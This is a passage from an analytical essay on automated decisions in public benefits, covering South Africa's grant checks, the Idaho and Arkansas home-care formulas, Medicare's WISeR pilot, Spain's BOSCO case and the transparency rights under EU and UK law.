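The government's strongest argument is that it would have to find the money to expand the grant. In 2024/25 it expected to spend R321.6 billion more than it collected, and it was already paying about R250 billion a year in social grants. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, told the Supreme Court of Appeal that the changes the applicants wanted could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion. In October 2026 the Treasury estimated that, if the ruling stood, the grant's annual cost could rise from R36 billion to R74 billion. The estimates differ partly because the High Court ordered a plan for increases without saying how large they should be.

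Jason Brickhill, who represented the applicants, replied that the Treasury was quoting the highest possible costs. The R20 increase in 2024 had cost about R2 billion, less than 1 per cent of spending on grants, and he said his clients wanted increases of roughly that size. He argued that if the government needed to limit the number of recipients, it should change the eligibility criteria openly.

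That is a good answer to the hidden cut, but the courts may reject an open limit too, since the same applicants persuaded the High Court to strike down the R624 limit and the R370 payment. Even so, a court can judge an open limit on its merits. The government would have to explain why it could afford that figure and no more, and people like Lindiwe would know what they were arguing against.

The second defence of the bank check is that it prevents fraud. The Treasury said that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably, and that without the check the grant would in effect go to everyone who asked. Self-declaration is easy to abuse, but refusing someone over a burial gift does not prevent fraud. Barriers also do not necessarily direct the grant to the neediest people. A presentation by the Institute for Economic Justice (2026) suggests that people with higher means are better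 able to overcome the obstacles to applying and being paid.

The third defence is speed, since the government had to pay millions of people during a lockdown in 2020. Twala accepted that it had acted swiftly. The need for speed explains why the grant began online, but the government only excluded applications made in other ways in April 2022. At the appeal hearing, Judge Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown. Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and the social development department, replied that about 15 million people were on the system and that processing them by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". The government also pointed to self-help kiosks at SASSA offices, call centres and visits to communities.

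Van Eeden's warning is unconvincing because the court did not order SASSA to abandon its software. According to GroundUp, Brickhill replied that the order only gives new applicants another way to apply, for the minority who cannot do so online. The applicants in the case put that group at about 14 per cent of eligible people, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*. That could be more than two million people, so the extra work would be considerable, but SASSA already offers in-person applications for its other grants.

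### Waiting for the appeal

Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026), published that day, reports that the social development department has a policy ready for permanent income support, but the Treasury insisted that it wait for the ruling. The government has meanwhile extended the existing grant, which about 8 million people receive, to March 2028.

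The applicants might not benefit immediately even if they win. The government has asked the court to suspend any finding of invalidity for at least 12 months, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*. The government says it needs time to respond and that suddenly losing the checks would encourage fraud. An eligible person whom SASSA had refused every month since the case began in July 2023 would have missed about R14,600 by November 2026.

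## Home-care cuts in Idaho and Arkansas and the right to a hearing

South Africans could take their refusals to court because their constitution promises social assistance. The US constitution doesn't, but it forbids the states to take anyone's property without due process of law. Since 1970, American courts have treated benefits that the law entitles people to as property. Disabled people in Idaho and Arkansas relied on this when formulas cut the care that allowed them to live at home. The Arkansas claimants also argued that their state had adopted its formula unlawfully. They won in both states, but they waited years, and neither victory guaranteed anyone a particular amount of care.

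### Benefits as property

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before stopping their payments. Someone whose welfare stops by mistake may have nothing to live on while she contests the decision, so a later hearing comes too late. The Court also observed that few people who depend on benefits have the security and tenacity to pursue an appeal.

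Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court explained how judges should decide what procedure a person is owed. They weigh her interest in what she stands to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. George Eldridge received disability insurance, which does not depend on being poor. The Court decided that it was enough for him to put his case in writing before the payments stopped and have a hearing afterwards.

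### Idaho changes its formula

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for a place in an institution. The money comes from Medicaid, the state-run health programme for people on low incomes, which has federal support. Each person's services may not cost more than their annual budget. About 3,300 people took part in 2013.

*K.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 ruling by Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the state set the budgets. An assessor visited each person and filled in a six-page form about that person's needs. The choices for toileting, for example, were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. The assessor copied the answers into a computer, and the software added or subtracted a sum for each answer. The budget for one claimant, K.C., started at $24,476.75. The software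 subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments.

In July 2011 the state's health department replaced an earlier version of this formula. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, the starting sum fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, the weights changed, and the need for help with mobility no longer counted. The department said it wanted to take account of where people lived. The drop in the starting sum overstates the cuts, because the new formula could add thousands of dollars for a person's living situation. Neither ruling lists how much each claimant lost. *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*, a press release from the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represented them, gives only a total.

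The letters sent that autumn stated the new budget but gave no reason for the change. The ACLU of Idaho says the department at first refused to disclose the formula, calling the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets". Twelve people sued in January 2012, and within 16 days Winmill ordered the state to restore their services.

The department then proposed a better letter, with a copy of the person's calculation attached. K.C. could have used it to check the arithmetic, but not to find out which answer or weight had changed since the year before. Winmill rejected this letter and two later versions.

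On appeal, the department argued that nobody could expect a budget to last beyond the year, because the state recalculated it annually. The Ninth Circuit replied that a state that grants a benefit cannot justify cutting it by citing its own procedure for reducing it. The department also argued that people lost nothing as long as they could appeal. The judges answered that people needed to know the reasons for a cut to prepare an appeal.

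### What the lawsuit uncovered

The case allowed the claimants' lawyers to examine the department's data and question its officials under oath. To build the formula, the department had started with the records of 3,512 people. It discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Others had identity numbers that matched nobody, lacked an assessment, or contained impossible figures, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. In the end the software used 733 records, about a fifth of the original set.

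The department's analyst said the sample was still statistically significant, but he had also found that one region was substantially underrepresented. That weakens his answer, because it suggests the records had not gone missing at random. Winmill also thought that, with so many known errors, there were probably others that nobody had found.

The department itself estimated that the formula would give 10 to 15 per cent of people too little. It pointed out in its defence that the average person spent less than her budget. Winmill replied that this was no help to the hundreds of people whose budgets were too small. The department had never checked how many there were, and it had not recalculated the formula every year, although it knew it should. A manager testified that the department had always intended to test the formula regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

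Before the department abolished an earlier form of human review, reviewers had raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. This suggests that abolishing the review left many mistakes uncorrected. The share of all budgets that were wrong may have been lower than 62 per cent, because people with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review.

The remaining appeal was difficult to use. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined that phrase, and she did not have to explain a refusal. The department would not allow the assessors' scoring booklet at hearings because a publisher owned the copyright, although a difference of a few points in the scoring could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Almost 39 per cent of the people in the programme had no legal guardian. When a lawyer asked how the department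 made sure that people with nobody to help them could appeal, the manager said she was not aware that it did anything.

In March 2016 Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it took people's property arbitrarily, and that the appeals process was also unconstitutional. He gave the department 90 days to produce plans to repair the formula and test it regularly, define "health and safety", find a competent helper for everyone who appealed, and let people use their scores as evidence. But he refused to rule that Idaho must ignore its budget when it decides how much care to provide. The department had already agreed, in a partial settlement, to open its budget methods to public inspection.

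A settlement later that year required the state to develop a new system with advice from the people who would use it. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has still not introduced a fair one, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps a judge carry out an order, to speed up the work.

The original claimants got their services back within weeks, but Winmill did not extend the order to everyone else in the programme until March 2014. Nobody received compensation for the care they had missed. The constitution generally prevents federal courts from making a state pay for past losses, so Idaho kept whatever it had saved before each order took effect. A state in that position has little financial reason to settle quickly.

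### Arkansas replaces its nurses

Ruth is invented, but much the same thing happened in Arkansas to Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had Alzheimer's disease. Both received home care through Medicaid. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used her judgment to decide how many hours of care to allow. That January, the state's human services department began to calculate the hours with a method called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into groups by their answers to an assessment.

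The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the federal government had approved the state's programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. That was reasonable, because two nurses may award different hours of care to people with the same needs. But the department could have tested whether its tool gave people enough help before it took the decision away from the nurses.

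The claimants alleged that they lost 43 per cent of their hours on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a 2017 state supreme court decision. At that rate, a person with 40 hours of help a week would keep about 23. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the claimants, reports in *ARChoices* that about a hundred people came to it within a year. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20 and 60 per cent of them. People who go to a lawyer are not typical, and others in the programme gained hours, but the department had released no data on who gained and who lost. The algorithm was 16 pages long, and senior officials testified that they did not understand it.

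In the first lawsuit, a federal judge ruled in 2016 that the department had not properly told people how it would now calculate their hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). The department could still make the same cuts after giving proper notice, so in January 2017 seven people sued in state court to stop it from using the formula at all. They argued that it had adopted a new rule without properly consulting the public. The state supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favour, and on 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula until it had adopted the rule properly.

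Within days, the department proposed an emergency rule, and the Legislative Council, a committee of state legislators, approved it the same week, according to Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen suspended that rule too and held the department in contempt of court. In 2019 the supreme court overturned the contempt finding because the department had not broken the express terms of his order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). A dissenting judge wrote that the department appeared to have got round the order by "running to the legislature". By then the department had properly adopted a new rule, and the lower court had lifted its ban.

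### One flaw in thousands of cases

The Mathews test works well enough when an official may have made a mistake about one person. Suppose an Idaho assessor enters "assistance" for a man who needs total support with toileting. All three factors favour a hearing, because he loses care he cannot do without, the risk of such a mistake is considerable, and it costs the state little to let him see the form and correct it.

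Suppose the assessor enters everything correctly, but the formula ignores mobility, and 400 people each lose $6,000 a year as a result. An independent test that would reveal the flaw costs $400,000, about as much as Winmill awarded the claimants' lawyers for four years' work. A judge who weighs that cost against one person's loss will find it 67 times as large as the yearly loss, but if she counts all 400 people, the test costs $1,000 each and prevents a loss of $2.4 million every year.

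In Mathews, the Supreme Court told judges to consider cases in general rather than rare exceptions, so they can take into account everyone a formula affects. But a hearing officer normally sees one file. He may assume the appellant is an unlucky exception, and even if he suspects the formula is at fault, he may lack the power to change it. In Idaho, hearing officers could only uphold a decision or send it back.

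The government can multiply its costs in the same way. If everyone were entitled to a hearing before any change to the formula took effect, Idaho would need more than 3,000 hearings for every update, and might never correct anything. It makes more sense to test the formula once, in public, and keep hearings for facts about the person. But this means that claimants need two kinds of challenge, since different faults call for different evidence:

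| Fault | Evidence a claimant needs | What a successful challenge changes |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor misjudged how much help she needs | Her assessment and medical records | Her own budget |
| The assessor added up her scores wrongly | The scoring booklet | Her own budget |
| The formula leaves out mobility | The old and new formulas | Budgets for everyone who needs help to move around |
| The department built the formula on poor records | The data and a statistician | Possibly every budget |
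| The department never consulted the public | A record of how it adopted the formula | Whether the department may use the formula at all |

A claimant can manage the first challenge with a relative's help. The last three usually need lawyers and a group of claimants, so it mattered that sixteen people could represent everyone in the Idaho programme. Individual appeals still help to expose a bad formula if somebody collects the results. Reviewers raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered, which should have alerted the department long before a judge asked about it.

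### When a formula counts as a rule

Under American administrative law, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before it decides. The federal definition of a rule covers agency statements that will apply in the future and that carry out law or policy, and Arkansas has a similar statute. A formula that decides how many hours of help everyone will receive looks very much like such a rule, whether the agency writes it in English or in code. If the Arkansas department had consulted people properly in 2015, Ledgerwood's family could have asked, before he lost any care, how the new method would affect someone with cerebral palsy.

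Agencies can reply that they change their software too often to hold a consultation on every adjustment, and the law does exempt rules about an agency's internal procedure. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, would require consultation when officials must use a system to decide about benefits or liberty, its design rules out reasoning that the law allows, and it shapes the official record that a court will later read. His clearest example is a program that immigration officers use to recommend whether to detain someone. The agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Idaho's 2011 change would probably also meet his test, because the department required the formula, stopped counting mobility, and used the software to write the budget letters.

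Consultation also has limits. People cannot comment usefully on a 16-page algorithm that senior officials do not understand, so an agency would also have to publish the formula's results for hypothetical claimants. Even then, the agency does not have to follow the comments. In Arkansas, the claimants' victory lasted only until the department had followed the right procedure, because Griffen's ruling left the state free to adopt an equally harsh formula as long as it did so in public. Public adoption has some value because it lets legislators and voters know who chose the cuts, but it does not restore anyone's hours.

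The law professor Danielle Citron had foreseen much of this in her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*. She argued that American law protects people with hearings when an agency decides about one person and with public comment when it makes a rule for everyone. Software can make rules and decide cases at once. Programmers can change a policy when they turn it into code, without any public comment, and when the code decides a case there may be no reasons for a hearing to examine. She proposed that systems record the rules they applied in each case, that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on a computer's decision, and that agencies test their software and avoid automating policies that have never been through public consultation.

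Her proposals would have helped in both states. A trail would have shown K.C. why her budget had changed, and Winmill eventually ordered regular testing. The main objection is that these safeguards cost money, and agencies often automate to save money. But skipping them was also expensive for Idaho, whose failure to test left it with a formula that a court found unconstitutional and a lawsuit that has lasted more than a decade.

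### Paying contractors from the savings

Idaho and Arkansas gained from the cuts only by spending less. In a newer federal programme, the companies that review treatments also earn money when they refuse to approve them. Medicare, which insures people over 65 and some disabled people, has traditionally required advance approval for very few treatments. A pilot called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model), which runs from 1 January 2026 to the end of 2031, requires a review of more than a dozen treatments in six states. A doctor can ask a private contractor for approval beforehand, or treat the patient and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. The contractors use AI and similar technology in their reviews.

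The government's reason is that Medicare pays for too much useless or fraudulent treatment. The *WISeR Model RFA*, published by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, attributes a substantial part of health spending to fraud, waste and abuse. There is some evidence of wasteful spending on the treatments CMS chose. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, finds that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds, ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma. Prices explain part of the gap, but people in Oklahoma are unlikely to need almost five times as much. Doctors also have a financial incentive to provide more treatment, since Medicare pays them for each one.

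CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out how the contractors earn their share. CMS starts from the treatment's average cost in the region if the refusal comes before treatment, or from what Medicare would have paid if it comes afterwards. It then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the contractor's accuracy and speed. CMS says this does not encourage wrongful refusals, because a clinician must review every refusal, doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like, and the agency audits decisions. A contractor also earns nothing from a refusal that is overturned.

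These safeguards are better than anything Idaho had, but the last one depends on people challenging their refusals. The Supreme Court noted in Goldberg that people who depend on benefits often do not appeal. Suppose a contractor earns $500 for each refusal and nothing for each approval. If it wrongly refuses 100 patients and 20 of them get the decision overturned, it keeps $40,000 for the other 80, unless the audits catch the mistakes. CMS could have avoided the problem by paying contractors for each accurate review, whether it ended in approval or refusal.

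Patients may also find it hard to rely on Goldberg. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, argues that programmes like WISeR violate due process because the appeal comes only after the harm. But the recipients in Goldberg were about to lose payments they already received, whereas a WISeR contractor usually refuses a treatment the patient has not yet had. The patient keeps her insurance and her right to appeal, so a court might decide that a later hearing is enough, as it was for Eldridge.

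Members of Congress have challenged WISeR under the requirement that federal agencies send new rules to Congress, which can then vote to cancel them. The health department, which includes CMS, never sent WISeR to Congress. It said the notice announcing the programme was only guidance and changed nobody's right to treatment. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, disagreed in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). In the full decision, which Senator Ron Wyden placed in the Congressional Record (2026), GAO reasoned that the programme hands decisions to new companies, which use new technology and earn money in a new way. It said these changes could affect who gets treatment even though the coverage criteria are the same.

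This is close to Stone and Mittelstadt's argument that a new party to a power relation needs its own authorisation. CMS does have a general mandate, because Congress had passed a law that allows the health department to test new ways of paying for care. A vote can help to settle whether that law was meant to cover contractors who profit from refusals. On 16 July 2026 the Senate voted along party lines against cancelling the programme (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). That is weaker authorisation than a vote to create the programme, but voters at least know which senators chose to keep it.

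The senators voted without some of the evidence. CMS had written to four of the six contractors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. The letters became public on 27 October, more than three months after the vote, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had sued for them.

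## Electricity discounts in Spain and the right to see how a program decides

The claimants in Idaho learned how the state had built its formula because their lawsuit let them examine its data and question officials. In Spain, Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions, had not applied for any benefit and went to court just to see a program. The program, BOSCO, determines who gets the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for people who struggle to pay them. Civio asked the government for BOSCO's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, in September 2018. Seven years later Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand it over.

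### A yes or no without reasons

According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judgment that settled the case, the discount on the energy part of the bill is 35 per cent for vulnerable consumers and 50 per cent for severely vulnerable ones. To qualify, most people must have a household income below a limit, which can be higher for larger households and for circumstances such as disability or gender-based violence. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify for the basic discount whatever their income.

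Suppose a widow called Carmen applies for the discount by sending a form to her electricity company, which enters her details in BOSCO on the ministry's website. The program checks whether she meets the requirements and shows the company a yes or a no, which the company must follow. The company doesn't see her income or learn whether she has been a victim of violence, which is a good reason for the ministry to do the checking. But the company also can't tell Carmen why she was refused, and the ministry gives her no other way to find out. She can complain to the consumer services, but she has to guess what went wrong. She gets an explanation only if BOSCO can't complete the check, in which case the company must tell her the reason.

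Civio reported that BOSCO was refusing widows who were entitled to the discount and making large families give a form of consent that the rules did not require. Civio wanted to see the code so that it could confirm what applicants had told it and look for other faults, according to FSFE (2026), a group that campaigns for free software. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) adds that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount. Civio blames the complicated application process and the unexplained refusals as well as the software, so the figure doesn't show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused.

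### Seven years of refusals

The ministry did not answer Civio's request in time, which counts as a refusal under Spanish law. In February 2019 the national transparency council ordered it to release the technical specification and the test results, but not the code, which the council considered protected by copyright.

A court upheld that decision in December 2021. It reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure. If Carmen disagreed with a refusal, she could appeal and prove that she met the legal requirements, regardless of how the program had worked. The court also thought the released documents already showed how BOSCO operated. In April 2024 the National Court rejected Civio's appeal, relying on a government report that warned that attackers might use undiscovered weaknesses in the code to read or alter applicants' data, or to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's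 computers.

The argument about appeals is reasonable for an applicant with good records and patience. It is weaker for people who don't realise that the refusal was a mistake, and an appeal leaves the same fault in place for the next applicant. The first court also assumed that when BOSCO could not complete a check, the applicant would be asked for documents rather than refused. But the ministerial order that the Tribunal Supremo quotes requires companies to reject the application in that situation.

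### What the Supreme Court weighed

Spain's transparency law allows the government to withhold information only if doing so is justified and proportionate in the particular case. The Supreme Court held that the National Court, having found a risk, should also have weighed it against the public interest in seeing the code.

The judges agreed that the state held the copyright, and rejected Civio's argument that the code was in effect a regulation and therefore could not be copyrighted. But copyright exists mainly so that authors can recover their costs and profit from their work. The ministry had created BOSCO to carry out a public duty and was not selling it, so it had little to lose from disclosure. It could also forbid Civio to reuse or circulate the code. A private supplier would have a stronger case against disclosure, because a competitor could copy its product. An agency can prevent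 that dispute by requiring a right of inspection when it buys the software.

The government's experts had said that disclosing any program's code makes its security weaknesses more serious. The judges replied that accepting this argument would keep the source code of every public program secret. Disclosure can also improve security, because outsiders find weaknesses that the ministry can then fix. Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. These points are a convincing answer to a blanket refusal, but they don't establish how dangerous it would be to release BOSCO's code. The code contains no personal data, but the program has access to sensitive records, and the judges noted that the government had not described the risks well enough. At the hearing, Civio had offered a narrower alternative, asking for at least the part of the code that makes the decision. Checking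 whether BOSCO applies the right income limit to Carmen doesn't require knowing how it connects to the tax agency's database.

The deciding factor was that BOSCO decides on a social right without giving reasons. Errors are therefore hard to notice, and the program repeats them in every similar case. The judges also found that a description of how it works was not enough. A specification records what the programmers were supposed to write, but checking whether they wrote it requires the code.

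Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) presents the judgment as requiring transparency for every public algorithm that affects people's rights. The judgment is a strong precedent, but the judges said only that transparency may sometimes require access to the source code. Other agencies can therefore still argue that a description of their programs is enough.

Although Civio won the case, its *Management Report 2025* says that the government had still not delivered the source code at the end of that year and that Civio planned to enforce the judgment in 2026. The files listed in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include the functional analysis, the use cases and the court papers, but no source code. Spanish authorities often ignore such orders. Between 2015 and March 2025, Civio counted 324 failures by central government to comply with transparency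 rulings, and 942 by regional and local bodies. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing to use the judgment to request information about other algorithms, including some in social security and the public employment service.

### Why a government owes people reasons

In the first court's view, Carmen is owed the right result and a way to correct a wrong one. If she gets both, it is not obvious why the ministry should also have to show anyone how it decided.

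In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy* (2022), the political philosophers Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari start from the premise that officials get their authority from elected lawmakers. They argue that officials' decisions are democratically legitimate only if officials serve the lawmakers' aims, act on reasons that fit those aims, and make those reasons accessible to the public. Without access to the reasons, citizens cannot tell whether officials are carrying out the law or replacing it with something else.

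A decision can be correct and still fail this test. Suppose a machine-learning program refused Carmen because few people on her street had qualified in the past. If her income is above the limit, the result is right, but parliament never made her street a reason for refusal. BOSCO's programmers, by contrast, were translating published rules into code. If they did so correctly, BOSCO refuses people for the reasons the law gives, and the remaining problem is secrecy, which the ministry can end whenever it likes. A complex learned model might be hard to understand even if its owner published everything. Beckman and his co-authors don't conclude that governments must avoid such models, but they think it matters how far a model replaces decisions that people used to make for accessible reasons, and whether the institutions around it still provide such reasons.

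Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that governments owe explanations to the political community as well as to the person affected. He says reasonably competent citizens must be able to work out whether those in power have a right to that power and use it properly. This explains why Civio had a claim even though it had never applied for a discount. A letter telling Carmen that her income was too high might satisfy her without letting anyone outside the ministry discover that the program was refusing widows all over the country. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it described Civio as a watchdog that helps protect democracy.

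Defenders of automation reply that human officials are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argue that people often demand more of algorithms than of humans. For example, we accept a judge's stated reasons without examining what happened in her brain.

That is a fair objection to anyone who wants every calculation inside a machine explained, but it does little to help the ministry's case. When a caseworker writes "income above the limit", he commits himself to a reason that Carmen can check against her tax return, whatever else was on his mind. BOSCO gave her no such reason. Its code also applies the same instructions to everyone, so reading it is more like reading the manual that tells caseworkers how to calculate income than like scanning a judge's brain. A government that kept such a manual secret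 would also owe the public an explanation.

### Four things a person might see

"Transparency" can refer to several kinds of information, which are useful to different people. Suppose the income limit for Carmen's household is €12,600 a year. Her income is €11,000, but the program adds €3,000 from her late husband's last pension payments and refuses her the discount.

| What she receives | What it would show here | What it helps her or others to challenge |
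|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the decision | Income of €14,000 is above the limit of €12,600 | The refusal of her own application |
| The data used | €3,000 of the income belonged to her husband | A wrong or outdated record |
| The rule in plain words | Only the income of living household members counts | The rule itself, in court or in an election |
| The source code | The program never removes a dead spouse's income | The same mistake in every widow's case |

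The reasons and the data are the most useful to Carmen. With them, she could see the mistake in a minute and send in a death certificate. She couldn't understand the source code unless she could program, and an expert might need weeks to read it. But as in Idaho, a successful appeal might correct only her own case, so Civio needs the code to show that the same mistake will affect other widows.

The plain-language rule is the only one of the four that most voters could discuss. They might decide that €12,600 is too low, a political objection that correct programming would not answer. Experts also need the rule to compare with the code, because they cannot tell from code alone whether a program breaks the law.

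Source code reveals less about a program that learns from past cases. The code may contain only the learning procedure, while the rule for deciding cases is spread over thousands of numbers derived from the data. An investigator would need those numbers, information about the training data, and permission to run the model on invented applicants. Even when the rules are fixed, an investigator needs the current code. Civio asked for the version in use in 2018, and a program can change a good deal during seven years of litigation.

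### When secrecy is meant to stop cheating

Governments also keep criteria secret because people might exploit them, but this is a poor reason to hide BOSCO's rules. A published decree already sets the income limit, and someone who lowers her income to qualify really does have less money. An applicant could lie about the size of her household, but knowing the code would hardly make that easier, and the remedy is to check her documents.

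The argument for secrecy is much stronger when an agency is choosing whom to check. In 2026 the UK's welfare department trialled a model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age, and it kept some of the criteria confidential. These criteria suggest which claims to check, but they don't determine who is entitled to money. Suppose fraudulent claimants often change their bank details just before a payment. If the department published this, they would make the change a week earlier, and the model would start to miss them. Tax authorities don't tell people exactly what triggers an audit either.

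But keeping a clue secret helps only if people can easily change what it measures. A claimant can choose when to change her bank details but not how old she is, so if age is one of the criteria, publishing this would do little to help cheats. Keeping it secret would make unfair treatment harder to discover. That worry is realistic, because the Guardian reported in December 2024 that the department had itself found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality when it assessed an earlier model, which vetted requests for advances of Universal Credit.

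The department could also publish results without revealing the clues. Suppose the model selects 1,000 claims and reviewers find errors in 300. The other 700 people have had to collect documents and worry about their rent for nothing. A fraudster could not learn how to avoid selection from the number of claims selected, the number with errors, how many of the 700 people were disabled, or how the model compared with choosing claims at random. An independent auditor could examine the confidential criteria and report whether they were lawful.

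Keeping clues confidential is also much harder to defend once they affect a payment. If the department stops someone's money, it should be able to point to a fact that matters under the benefit rules, such as undeclared savings. A high risk score is a reason to look for savings, but it doesn't show that the person has any.

### What European law lets a claimant demand

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A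 law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them, so a benefit claimant's protection depends partly on national law.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by saying that its software only advises. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The electricity company had to follow BOSCO's result. The Tribunal Supremo notes that in November 2024 Spain's data protection authority classified BOSCO as an automated decision under Article 22 and rejected the idea that it was merely a lookup tool.

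Article 15(1)(h) then entitles Carmen to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

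So the ministry could not meet its duty to Carmen by sending her BOSCO's source code. It could tell her that she would have qualified if her recorded income had been €1,400 lower, and she would probably notice the pension. But that explanation would not let Civio check the program, so the Spanish case rested on transparency law. The GDPR also allows national laws to restrict access for important public purposes, including social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. An agency could use such a law to protect the clues it uses to detect fraud.

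Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use high-risk AI systems, including those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. If a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a human made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

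It is unclear when people can start using Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which for uses such as benefits now begin on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a section on remedies, outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so it arguably already applies. But it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, and a claimant would be unwise to count on it before December 2027. It may never help people like Carmen, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by humans, as BOSCO appears to do.

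The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction in Article 22 with permission to make such decisions, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive information such as health data, and would cover a program that assessed Ruth's disability. The Act states more clearly than the EU's text that people can contest a decision even when a statute authorises it. But a British claimant has to use her rights after the decision, while an agency in the EU needs a specific legal ground before it can automate the decision.

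The British safeguards also apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and UK courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling. If a model in the Universal Credit trial selects a claim and a caseworker then examines it and stops the payment, the department can say that a person made the decision. The claimant could still appeal against the loss of her money, but she would probably have no right under the 2025 Act to contest the confidential criteria that led to the review.

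## Australian care assessments that officials could not override

British law gives people fewer rights over a decision if a human took a meaningful part in it. In Australia, when an older person applies for government-funded help at home, an assessor interviews her and an official called an assessment delegate signs the result. But since November 2025, neither has been able to change the level of funding that an algorithm calculates from the assessor's answers. Critics soon compared this to Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of Australians.

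### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. People out of work had to report their earnings every fortnight, and these determined their benefit for that fortnight. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, compared the reports with yearly income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person couldn't produce old payslips to explain why, the software spread the income evenly over the fortnights.

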